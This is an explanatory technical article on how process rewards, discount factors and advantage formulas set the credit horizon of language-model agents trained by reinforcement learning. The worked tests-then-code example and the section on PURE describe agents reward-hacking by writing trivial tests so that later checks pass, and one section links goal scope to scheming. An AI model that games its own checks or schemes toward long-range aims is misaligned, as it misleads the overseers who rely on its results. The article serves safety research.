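# Process rewards, intermediate grading and the credit horizon of language-model agents

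## Rewards, credit and the reach of a model's goals

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns. It writes text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result and continues until it gives a final answer. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Usually the score depends only on the end result, such as whether the final answer is correct. Process rewards are scores for the intermediate steps.

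Researchers mostly study process rewards as a way to train more capable agents, but these rewards may also matter for safety. When every step of a long run gets its credit from the end of the run, training favours steps whose benefits come late, and possibly models that aim at late results. Rewarding intermediate steps might reduce how far ahead it is useful for the model to plan, and so how far ahead its learned goals extend. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the training algorithm uses the rewards.

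### One task in ten turns

The table shows an example in which an agent finds out why a shop's revenue report has the wrong total for March. The right-hand columns show how much of the final reward reaches each turn under three discount factors (γ).

| Turn | What the agent does | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in the folder | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens the report script | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
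| 3 | Opens the sales table | 1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 | Guesses a column name and gets an error | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 5 | Prints the real column names | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 6 | Adds up the March sales | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 7 | Finds that the script subtracts refunds twice | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 8 | Corrects the script | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 9 | Runs it again | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 | Reports the corrected total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

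A trajectory is the whole sequence from prompt to final answer. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* notes that trajectories are also called "episodes" or "rollouts". The policy is the rule that chooses the next action based on what has happened so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training changes its weights. A reward is a number attached to a step. Here, a program compares the reported total with the correct one at turn 10 and gives an outcome reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

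The return from a given turn, or reward-to-go, is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the rewards that come later:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ = 1, listing the files at turn 1 gets full credit for the reward earned by the correct total nine turns later. With γ = 0.9 it gets 0.39 of that reward, and with γ = 0 it gets none, because each turn is credited only with its own reward.

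A return alone does not show whether an action was a good choice, since an easy task yields high returns whatever the agent does. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the expected return after a particular action minus the expected return from the same situation when the policy acts normally: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose that after the error at turn 4 the agent normally succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, but in 60 of 100 when it prints the column names first. Printing them then has an advantage of 0.2. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

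### What outcome-only training credits

Estimating V(s) for every situation normally takes a second network, called a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and later used for its R1 reasoning model, doesn't need a critic. It has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If four attempts at the revenue task end with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO subtracts the group's mean (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. GRPO then assigns each trajectory's advantage to every token, or word fragment, that the model wrote in it.

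Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derived this uniformity from the standard equations. With a reward only at the end and no discount (γ = 1), the return is the same at every position in the trajectory. GRPO also subtracts the same group average at every position, so a token's position doesn't affect the result. In a successful run, the wrong guess at turn 4 gets as much reinforcement as the discovery at turn 7. Omitting the discount is standard practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers optimize the completion as a whole rather than its individual tokens.

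Researchers still start from this baseline. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) uses a multi-turn version of GRPO in which all generated tokens in a trajectory share one advantage. *DRACO* (2026) treats this identical credit as the method's defining limitation.

The credit horizon of an action is the number of later steps whose rewards can change the update to that action. Outcome-only GRPO assigns credit crudely, but its credit horizon is the longest possible, extending to the end of the trajectory. The crudeness also matters less than it seems to, because training averages over many groups. An action such as listing the files occurs in both good and bad runs, so the updates that raise and lower its probability largely cancel. A step that occurs mainly in successful runs becomes more likely on balance, even if it comes early and no one looking at it could say why it helps.

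The averaging works less well as runs get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up that averages about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty. Mishra and colleagues describe a further problem with hard tasks. When all attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found that researchers respond to these difficulties in the same way in both training and evaluation, by building denser signals for individual steps.

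### Grading along the way

Some of those signals come from a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores intermediate steps. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built one for data-analysis agents, whose work is much like the revenue task. They first tried general-purpose PRMs, but using one to pick the best of several attempts did no better than a majority vote over the answers. These PRMs missed silent errors, where the code runs without raising an error but gives a wrong result, and they penalized harmless exploration such as a wrong guess at a column name. Their own model, DataPRM, can run code to check what a step did. It also has a middle grade for mistakes that the agent can still correct, so it should grade turn 4 leniently. Agents trained on its scores did better on two benchmarks than agents trained on outcomes alone.

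A per-turn verifier is a simpler tool, a rule or program that checks a single turn. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, trained a question-answering agent with exactly two turns, a search and then an answer. Rules gave 0.2 for a search call that executed correctly and 0.5 if the search results contained the answer, while an exact match in the final answer earned 1. The agent trained with outcome rewards alone made no successful searches and scored no exact matches, which was worse than the untrained model's average exact-match score of about 0.05. Adding the rules' scores to the final reward, to give one total for the whole trajectory, raised the exact-match score to 0.33. Giving the search turn its own advantage raised it to 0.50. These differences are large, but they come from a two-turn task, which is about the shortest an agent task can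 be.

Many tasks have no rule that could check a turn. For these, developers use rubric checkpoints, which are written criteria that a judge, usually another language model, applies at set points. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model break the intended behaviour in each turn of a dialogue into yes-or-no items. For one item, the judge checks whether the assistant suggests cheaper options, instead of writing a caption, when a user's van would cost more than a $500 target. This item has a weight of 0.2 within its turn and can count only after the agent has satisfied another item. *TRCA* (2026) applies rubric items to the change each action makes to the environment, and gives credit for finding relevant facts as well as for completing parts of the task. This is meant to give the agent something to learn from when successful runs are rare.

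In the revenue task, a PRM might score all ten turns, a rubric might test at turn 7 whether the agent has identified the double subtraction, and a verifier might check at turn 9 that the corrected script runs. All three graders produce numbers partway through a trajectory, but none of them determines how the algorithm uses those numbers.

### From intermediate grades to narrower goals

The idea that such grading could limit a model's goals is a chain of three claims:

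1. Intermediate grades shorten the credit horizon, because a step can earn its credit on the spot.
2. A shorter credit horizon trains the policy on shorter segments, stretches of a trajectory outside which later rewards do not count towards an action's credit.
3. A policy that learns from shorter segments acquires goals of narrower scope: the consequences that it acts to bring about lie closer in time.

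The chain matters because of scheming, which means behaving well in training as a strategy to serve later aims. A schemer needs an aim beyond the behaviour being evaluated, and Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) accordingly describes schemers as models with goals that extend past the training episode. A model that cares only about how the current turn goes has no reason to build up trust now and exploit it later. If the chain held, developers who adopted step-level grades for efficiency would also get some protection against scheming. They would also have a reason to worry about the usual practice of giving one reward at the end of ever longer tasks, since it lengthens the period over which planning is rewarded.

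*CM2* contains a counterexample to the first claim. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of turning the same checklists into advantages. In the trajectory-level version, they average all the items into one number for the whole dialogue, so an item that the agent satisfies in the sixth turn affects the update to the first. In the turn-level version, each turn gets an advantage from its own items only, so the sixth turn has no effect on the first. The judge grades equally often in both versions, but the credit horizon shrinks from the whole dialogue to a single turn. (They preferred coarse assignment with detailed criteria because they found it made training more stable.) One can therefore infer little about the credit horizon from the frequency of grading without knowing how the scores enter the update.

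The second claim is less open to dispute, at least as a description of what the optimizer directly rewards. If no reward after turn 5 can change the update to turn 5, the update cannot reinforce an action at turn 5 for what it actually led to at turn 8. The third claim is about what goals a neural network develops, which no formula for the advantage can settle.

### Three horizons

"Horizon" can mean four different things in this argument. Chen and colleagues define the horizon of a task as the number of decisions or actions needed to complete it. We can set that meaning aside, because the revenue task takes about ten turns however the agent learned to do it. The other three are the horizons of the optimizer, the grader and the policy.

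The optimizer's horizon is the credit horizon. Developers set it when they choose a discount factor and a formula for the advantage, and anyone with access to the training code can work it out.

The grader's horizon, or foresight, is how far a step's score depends on later consequences, whether the grader predicts or observes them. It varies a lot between graders. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the labels for a traditional PRM record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether it is on the right path. Judging correctness alone takes little foresight. A judge that scores turn 5 by how much it improves the chances of a correct total at turn 10 needs much more.

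The policy's horizon is its goal scope. Developers cannot set it directly or look it up, and have to infer it from behaviour.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, deliberately separates the first two of these. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, optimizes each step only for its own reward, which amounts to γ = 0, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. In the revenue task, an overseer could score turn 5 highly because the sum at turn 6 will require the column names, but the update to turn 5 does not use what actually happens at turn 6. The agent can still learn to work towards a distant result through steps whose usefulness the overseer can foresee. In outcome-only GRPO, by contrast, credit runs back through all ten turns, but checking the final total requires no foresight.

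The scope of a model's goals can differ from both. Farquhar and colleagues point out that agents trained myopically may still act over long stretches even when no one designs for it, much as models trained to predict only the next token produce coherent paragraphs. This behaviour may not reflect long-term goals, since an agent could presumably carry out a ten-turn plan out of habit, without aiming at anything beyond the current turn. Carlsmith notes that a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting them over all time. It might do just as well in training as a model whose goal covers only those ten minutes. The opposite mismatch also seems possible. A policy that received credit from all ten turns of the revenue task may have learned little more than to look at the files first and to rerun a script after changing it.

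## How an intermediate score enters the policy update

The credit horizon depends on how the algorithm turns scores into advantages, as the two versions of *CM2* showed. Researchers do this in at least five ways, which can favour different actions even when the scores are identical.

### Tests first, then code

Suppose an agent writes a small program in two steps, first the tests and then the code. A judge scores the quality of the tests, r(1), and a script scores the code by the share of those tests it passes, r(2). In one attempt, the agent writes thorough tests, which score 0.8, and the code passes half of them, which scores 0.5. In another attempt, the agent writes trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The judge, being lenient, still gives them 0.7, and the code passes them all and scores 1.0.

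A developer would want the thorough tests because they reveal that the code is faulty, but the trivial tests make the second score easy to earn. The table shows how much credit the test-writing step gets in each attempt. It omits the baseline that the algorithm subtracts, since it is the same for both attempts.

| Form of credit | Credit for writing the tests | Thorough | Trivial | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
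| Outcome only | r(2) | 0.5 | 1.0 | trivial, by 0.5 |
| Reward-to-go | r(1) + r(2) | 1.3 | 1.7 | trivial, by 0.4 |
| Step only | r(1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | thorough, by 0.1 |
| Potential-based shaping | r(1) − r(1) + r(2) | 0.5 | 1.0 | trivial, by 0.5 |
| Outcome plus step credit | r(2) + w·r(1) | 0.5 + 0.8w | 1.0 + 0.7w | trivial, unless w > 5 |
| Minimum | smaller of r(1) and r(2) | 0.5 | 0.7 | trivial, by 0.2 |

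Every row except the top one uses the judge's score for the tests, but the thorough tests get more credit only under step-only credit or when the developer gives the added step credit a very large weight. Long credit does badly in this example because the agent's early choice corrupts the later score. When the later score is sound and the early judge is wrong, long credit is more reliable.

### Reward-to-go

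The most direct way to use intermediate scores is to put them into the return. The advantage of a step is then its reward-to-go minus a baseline B:

A(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) − B

The Chinese company MiniMax uses this formula to train its M2 models, which it designed for agent work. Their runs can fill 192,000 tokens and contain thousands of actions, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives this length as the reason why outcome rewards are not enough. The reward at each step has three components:

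r(t) = α·r_process(t) + β·r_speed(t) + r_perf(t)

The process component penalizes the model for mixing languages and for malformed tool calls, and rewards well-structured reasoning between actions. The speed component compares the run's duration with a reference time, which encourages the agent to run tools in parallel. The performance component measures task success, and the coefficients α and β set the weights of process and speed relative to performance.

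MiniMax grades far more often than once per run, but without a discount the credit horizon is as long as in outcome-only training. If the agent garbles a tool call at step 40, the penalty lowers the advantage of step 3 as much as that of step 40. It leaves only the steps from 41 onwards unaffected, since they cannot have caused the error. Leaving out rewards that came before an action removes noise from the update without changing it on average.

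Frequent grading can even make an early action's credit depend more on later events, because the action gets credit for every score that follows, not only the final one. An early action that makes ten later checks easier to pass, such as writing trivial tests, therefore earns credit ten times.

MiniMax treats each pair of a context and the model's completion as a separate training sample, so that the model needs no information about how the agent software assembled or shortened the context. Splitting a run this way does not by itself shorten the credit horizon, because the advantage attached to each sample can still come from the full trajectory, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*.

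A discount factor would gradually reduce the weight of later rewards in the credit for an earlier step. Suppose that the code's score has weight w in the credit for the tests. Thorough tests then earn 0.8 + 0.5w and trivial tests earn 0.7 + w, so trivial tests earn more whenever w is above 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, w falls below 0.2 only if the code comes at least 16 steps after the tests. With a factor of 0.99, the code must come at least 161 steps after them. Under a mild discount, trivial tests therefore still earn more credit unless the two steps are far apart.

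### Credit for the step alone

Credit can also stop at the step itself:

A(t) = r(t) − b(t)

Here b(t) is a baseline for comparable steps. The formula amounts to reward-to-go with γ = 0, so its credit horizon includes no later steps. MONA uses it as a safeguard, and the turn-level version of *CM2* applies it to whole turns as steps.

At a much finer grain, the same form of credit appears in on-policy distillation. In this method a student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model grades every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point:

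A(t) = log π_teacher(token t) − log π_student(token t)

The advantage is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* sets the discount factor to zero, so later tokens don't affect each token's update. The lab considers a positive discount factor more mathematically correct but found that it didn't improve performance. The lab started with a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B-Base that scored 60% on AIME'24 competition problems and raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning on written solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

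A solution to such a problem can run to thousands of tokens, and in this training no token got credit for a correct final answer. The student could still improve because the teacher's preferences at each token reflect what tends to lead to good solutions. The lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave low grades to the tokens that began the wrong approach, but not to the wrong answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it.

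Step-only credit therefore depends entirely on the grader. Suppose a judge in the revenue task scored a second guess at the column name higher than printing the real names. The agent would keep learning to guess, however often the sum failed at the next turn, because the failure could not change the credit for the guess. Under reward-to-go, the failures would eventually count against guessing. But step-only training doesn't have to wait for a run to finish, and Thinking Machines Lab lists the ability to train on shorter or partial trajectories among the savings.

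With step-only credit, the agent can still be trained on long tasks. A step at turn 50 gets its score in a context that 49 earlier turns produced, and the policy has to learn to act well in that context. Step-only credit does not limit how much of the past the model can take into account.

### Potential-based shaping

Bonuses for progress can teach an agent the wrong behavior even when credit covers the whole run. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and rewarded it for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start, earning the bonus again on every loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which bonuses avoid this problem.

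Their method assigns every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, a loop that returns to its starting point now earns nothing, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The same cancellation works over a whole run. The shaped return from step t is

[r(t) + Φ(s(t+1)) − Φ(s(t))] + [r(t+1) + Φ(s(t+2)) − Φ(s(t+1))] + … + [r(T) + Φ(end) − Φ(s(T))]

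Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The end state has a potential of zero by convention, so the sum reduces to

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) − Φ(s(t))

The leftover term, −Φ(s), depends on the agent's state but not on its action. It lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. The intermediate terms still cancel when the discount factor γ is below 1, because the return multiplies the next step's −Φ(s′) by γ, which offsets the γΦ(s′) in F.

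By the theorem, a bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment and for every original reward. For any other bonus, there is some environment and reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so training runs with and without shaping can still produce different policies if they stop before reaching an optimal policy.

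In the tests-then-code example, the judge's score can serve as the potential of the state after the agent has written its tests. Thorough tests then add 0.8 to the reward at the first step and subtract 0.8 when the run ends, while trivial tests add and later subtract 0.7. These terms cancel, leaving only the code's score, so the trivial tests lead by 0.5, as they do without a judge. The credit horizon is again the rest of the trajectory.

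Shaping with the judge's scores can still help the agent learn the same preference sooner. Subtracting Φ(s(t)) from a return works like subtracting a baseline. A good potential removes the part of the return that only reflects how promising the agent's position already was, which makes the estimate of the action's own contribution less noisy.

All this happens only if the later deduction also counts against the earlier step. Under step-only credit, the deduction applies only to the coding step. The test-writing step keeps its score of 0.8 or 0.7, so the thorough tests still score 0.1 higher. Describing a reward as "progress" or as the change in the estimated chance of success doesn't specify how far back credit goes.

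Step-only credit reproduces the preferences of long credit if the potential is exactly V(s), the expected return from each state under the current policy. Step-only credit for the shaped reward is then r(t) + V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t)). Averaged over what can happen next, this equals the advantage A(s, a) computed from the full return. In the example, the state after thorough tests would have a value of 0.5 and the state after trivial tests a value of 1.0, so step-only credit would now favour the trivial tests by 0.5. A credit horizon of zero therefore gives no protection if the step's own score accurately predicts a later reward that the agent can corrupt.

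### Step credit on top of the outcome

Other methods keep GRPO's advantage for the whole trajectory and add a separate term for each step:

A(t) = A_outcome + w·c(t)

*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) obtains the step credit c(t) from a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. In this method, called DM-PRM, the decision model estimates the probability that each step made progress towards completing the task. DM-PRM then subtracts the average over all steps in the group of attempts and divides by the standard deviation or 0.1, whichever is larger. The researchers trained a small model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Adding the step credit raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in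 unfamiliar rooms, and on WebShop from 59.1% to 72.2%.

The outcome term has a credit horizon as long as the trajectory, while the score for a step affects only that step's credit. Fan and colleagues describe the added term as a policy gradient with a discount of zero and point out that it is not potential-based shaping, so it can change what the policy converges to.

In WebShop, comparing each step's score with the average of all steps trains the agent to browse more and buy less, although buying is the only way to succeed. The untrained agent chooses wrong options and buys wrong products, so these actions get low scores, while searching and going back get high ones. The problem is visible in the first batch of scores, before any update. The researchers therefore compared each WebShop step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases, and relied on the outcome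 term to train the choice between kinds of action. They also used a weight of 0.3 for WebShop, compared with 1 for the household tasks.

The balance between long and short credit can also shift during training. In the first iteration, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 household groups and 14 of 16 shopping groups. GRPO's outcome advantage is zero in such groups, apart from the effect of a small penalty for invalid actions, so nearly all of their update comes from step-only credit. The outcome term returns once some attempts succeed and disappears again if all of them do, so the formula has a long credit horizon only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

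Standardization also affects the balance between step credit and outcome, so two training runs with the same scores and the same weight w can reward opposite behaviour. In the tests-then-code example, the raw test scores differ by 0.1 and the raw outcomes by 0.5, so the step credit needs a weight above 5 to outweigh the outcome. Standardizing the outcomes and the test scores separately gives the thorough attempt −1 for its outcome and +1 for its tests, and the trivial attempt the reverse. The attempts then tie at a weight of 1, and any larger weight favours the thorough tests. A minimum of 0.1 on the standard deviation, as in DM-PRM, would halve these step credits and move the tie to a weight of 2.

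Some methods assign different advantages to different turns without any intermediate reward. GiGPO, one of the methods to which Fan and colleagues added their credit, finds states that recur across attempts at the same task and compares the final outcomes of the attempts that passed through each one. By Zhang's count, 56 of 69 papers on credit assignment are mainly about how a signal derived from the outcome reaches individual actions.

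Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, multiply the outcome advantage by a weight for each turn:

A(t) = w(t)·A_outcome

The agent answers hard search questions and, when its context fills up, writes a summary that cites the earlier turns with the most important evidence. If at least two successful attempts and no failed one cite similar turns, the algorithm strengthens the credit for those turns. If at least two failed attempts and no successful one cite them, it can strengthen the penalty. On the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the best competing methods by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The weights applied to the credit are positive, so they change its size but never its sign. A useful search in a failed run therefore still becomes less likely, as it would under plain GRPO.

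*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines a side effect of this last property. Failed runs often contain more tool calls, because agents tend to try again after an error, and each call is penalized even if it worked. Many implementations also average over tokens, which gives long failed runs extra weight. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative. The paper's remedy, TACA, raises the advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group by the same amount until their average is no longer negative. Combined with two other changes to tool-use training, it raised mean accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. The uniform shift does not shorten the credit horizon, because the difference in advantage between calls in successful and failed runs still comes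 from the outcome.

### Letting the worst step decide

Adding up step scores creates an incentive to take more steps. Ten steps that score 0.9 add up to 9, while five perfect steps add up to only 5. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identified the sum as the main cause of reward hacking in models that they trained on PRM scores. Their method, PURE, replaces it with the minimum:

G(t) = min( r(t), r(t+1), …, r(T) )

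PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/τ). When τ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum of the weighted scores is close to the minimum. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this method matched the performance of training on verified final answers with about 30% as many training steps. Training on the unweighted sum collapsed almost immediately.

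The credit horizon under PURE extends to the end of the trajectory, because any later step could have the lowest score. But a high score at one step no longer makes up for a low score at another. Suppose one plan scores 0.2 and then 1.0, while a steadier plan scores 0.6 and then 0.5. The first plan has the higher reward-to-go, 1.2 against 1.1, but the steadier plan has the higher minimum, 0.5 against 0.2. Training on the minimum therefore doesn't reward a policy for taking a very low score now to get a higher one later.

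PURE does give the agent an incentive to prevent low scores later on. In the tests-then-code example, thorough tests bring the code's score down to 0.5, below every score in the trivial attempt, so PURE favors the trivial attempt. PURE discourages plans that sacrifice an early score, but it can still reward an agent for making a later check too easy. The length of the credit horizon does not distinguish PURE from reward-to-go, since both use scores through the last step.

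### What developers disclose

MiniMax states that it uses reward-to-go but does not report the numbers that would determine how far credit reaches in practice. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the advantage without a discount and then, in the section on reward design, a return with a discount factor γ. It gives no values for γ, α or β, and no formula for the baseline. A reward 50 steps later would count in full if γ were 1, but would have only about 0.5% of its full weight if γ were 0.9 per step.

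MiniMax's *Forge*, which describes the company's training framework and covers the M2.5 model, lists the same three kinds of reward, but its formula for the advantage adds up only the speed and performance rewards. MiniMax may have left out the process rewards for brevity, or they may enter the update by another route, in which case a formatting penalty might affect only the step that incurred it. Even then, most of what makes a strategy good or bad would keep its long credit horizon, since the process rewards that MiniMax names concern language, tool-call format and the structure of reasoning. Task success and speed would still count towards early actions.

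*Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents with GRPO in synthetic environments, also limits its step-level check to format. A program inspects every tool call, and a malformed call ends the run at once with a reward of −1. If the run ends normally, a judge scores the outcome of the task, and this score provides the feedback on the agent's strategy.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes agent training with nearly outcome-only credit. As in GRPO, the training compares the reward of each complete run with the group's average. For reasoning tasks, judge models or other evaluation systems give a binary reward for the outcome. A later formula for the agent training gives the advantage a time index, but the report does not define an advantage that varies from step to step. Judgements about parts of a run enter earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. There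 the developers keep mistaken segments in the example trajectories but exclude them from the loss, so that the model can learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a set of specialist models, each trained with GRPO on its own domain. Rules and test cases supply the rewards where answers are easy to check. For other tasks, the model itself serves as the judge and grades trajectories using rubrics. Training also applies length penalties that differ between the model's reasoning modes. The report describes no reward for individual steps. It does not specify whether the judge returns one score per trajectory or several, or how the algorithm would distribute multiple scores.

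Announcements of new models can contain even less information about training. When Kimi launched its K3 model, it left further training details to a technical report, so the announcement doesn't establish which form of credit the developers used.

The clearest case of step-only credit in these reports is on-policy distillation, which comes after reinforcement learning on tasks. GLM-5 uses it as the final training stage, with earlier versions of the model as teachers. The advantage at each token is the same as in Thinking Machines Lab's method and has no term for later tokens. The developers use this stage to recover skills the model lost as they trained it for one objective after another. In DeepSeek-V4, on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists replaces a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for the entire vocabulary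 at each position, which it found more stable than using only the token the student wrote. Fu, Huang and colleagues see a shared shift toward on-policy distillation and also cite reports on Qwen3 and MiMo-V2-Flash.

These models learned from more than short-horizon credit, because the specialists that taught DeepSeek-V4 and some of GLM-5's teachers had been trained with GRPO. If whole-trajectory credit taught a specialist to open the right file early because doing so leads to a reward forty turns later, the specialist gives that action a high probability. The student then gets credit for the action immediately and can learn it without ever receiving the later reward.

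## What the grader bases its score on

Step-only credit keeps later rewards out of a step's update but, as the tests-then-code task showed, the step's own score can reintroduce their influence if it accurately predicts them. Suppose the developer replaces the judge of test quality with a model trained on past runs to predict the final pass rate. The new grader scores trivial tests 1.0 and thorough tests 0.5, so step-only credit now favours the trivial ones, although the update never uses the run's own pass rate.

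A developer can build such a grader by accident, because the success of a run is usually easier to label than the quality of a step. The same problem could arise for MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with approval that came from outcomes. The table lists the main ways to produce step scores.

| Source of the score | Does it depend on outcomes? | Whose forecast is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person or model labels the step correct or incorrect | No, if the labeller cannot see the final answer | Nobody's |
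| Share of sampled continuations that succeed | Yes, on the outcomes of the continuations | That of the model that writes them |
| Change in a second policy's chance of success | Yes, on the second policy's outcomes | The second policy's |
| Reward model that learns only from finished answers | Yes, through its training labels | The reward model's |
| Judge that compares a web page with the final report's rubric | Not on the outcome of this run | The rubric writer's and the judge's |
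| Usefulness of the pages that the agent opens after a search | Yes, on what the agent later finds | Nobody's (hindsight) |
| Likelihood of the action once the end of the run is known | Yes, on the actual outcome | Nobody's (hindsight) |
| Final acceptance tests, run again after each turn | Only on what the agent has achieved so far | Nobody's |
| Program that checks a single tool call | No | Nobody's |

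### Labels of correctness

The best-known step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset for which Lightman and colleagues (2023) had human annotators judge each step in solutions to mathematics problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of PRM800K at 800,000 labels for only 12,000 problems. A PRM trained on such labels scores the latest step from the problem and the solution so far, regardless of whether the solution later succeeds. According to *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the PRM learned to rank correct steps above both wrong and irrelevant ones. Judging a step irrelevant takes some idea of where the solution should go, so the score still involves some foresight.

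Rahman and colleagues replaced the annotators with a language model that checked every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, against 76% for a single check. Giving the model the correct answer biased its labels. It accepted flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejected sound steps when it was wrong. A PRM trained on these labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, a test of finding wrong steps, against 67.5 for one trained on the majority-vote labels. The difference is small, but it shows how the outcome can influence a label that should depend only on the step. A judge of test quality might likewise rate the trivial tests too highly if told that the code had passed.

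Labels of this kind also don't require a short credit horizon. In the most successful reinforcement learning run in *ScalePRM*, the PRM checked each solution step by step, but only its final verdict was used as the reward, so every token in a solution got the same credit. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model that learned from verified answers.

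### Sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a method from Wang and colleagues (2023), produces step labels without annotators. A model continues the solution several times from the step in question, and each continuation counts as 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, describe two ways to turn these results into a label:

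hard label = max( c(1), c(2), …, c(N) )

soft label = ( c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N) ) / N

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, and Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a model to judge finished answers.

The soft label estimates Q(s, a), the chance of success if the sampling model continues from this step, so it depends on both the step and the sampling model. On hard problems, a weak model may fail eight times after a good step, which makes the soft label too low. The hard label overestimates this chance because one lucky continuation is enough to make it positive. A PRM trained on either label predicts success, and step-only credit uses that prediction as the value of the step when training the policy.

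### A second policy's chances

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step score should measure progress, the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. They measure this change for a second policy, which they call the prover and write as μ:

A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)

A model called a process advantage verifier learns to predict this number, and the algorithm adds the weighted prediction to the ordinary outcome credit. The step scores add something only if the prover's chances of success differ from those of the policy being trained. If the prover and the policy were the same, the extra term would repeat the advantage that the outcome already provides, and the update would be equivalent to outcome-only training.

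A much stronger prover doesn't help, because it succeeds from almost anywhere. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a bad one. A prover that makes K attempts and keeps the best succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the policy's own chance of success. With K = 4, the chances are 76% and 34%, so the gap grows from 20 to 42 points. With K = 32, both are above 96% and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

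In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the method raised test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and needed about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion-parameter and the 9-billion-parameter policies, although both policies outperformed it within a few updates.

The choice of prover can also change which behaviour the score encourages. In the tests-then-code task, a prover that codes as badly as the agent passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, so its scores favour the trivial tests. A prover that writes flawless code passes both sets, so its scores favour neither. No prover's scores could favour the thorough tests, because the trivial ones earn the maximum pass rate.

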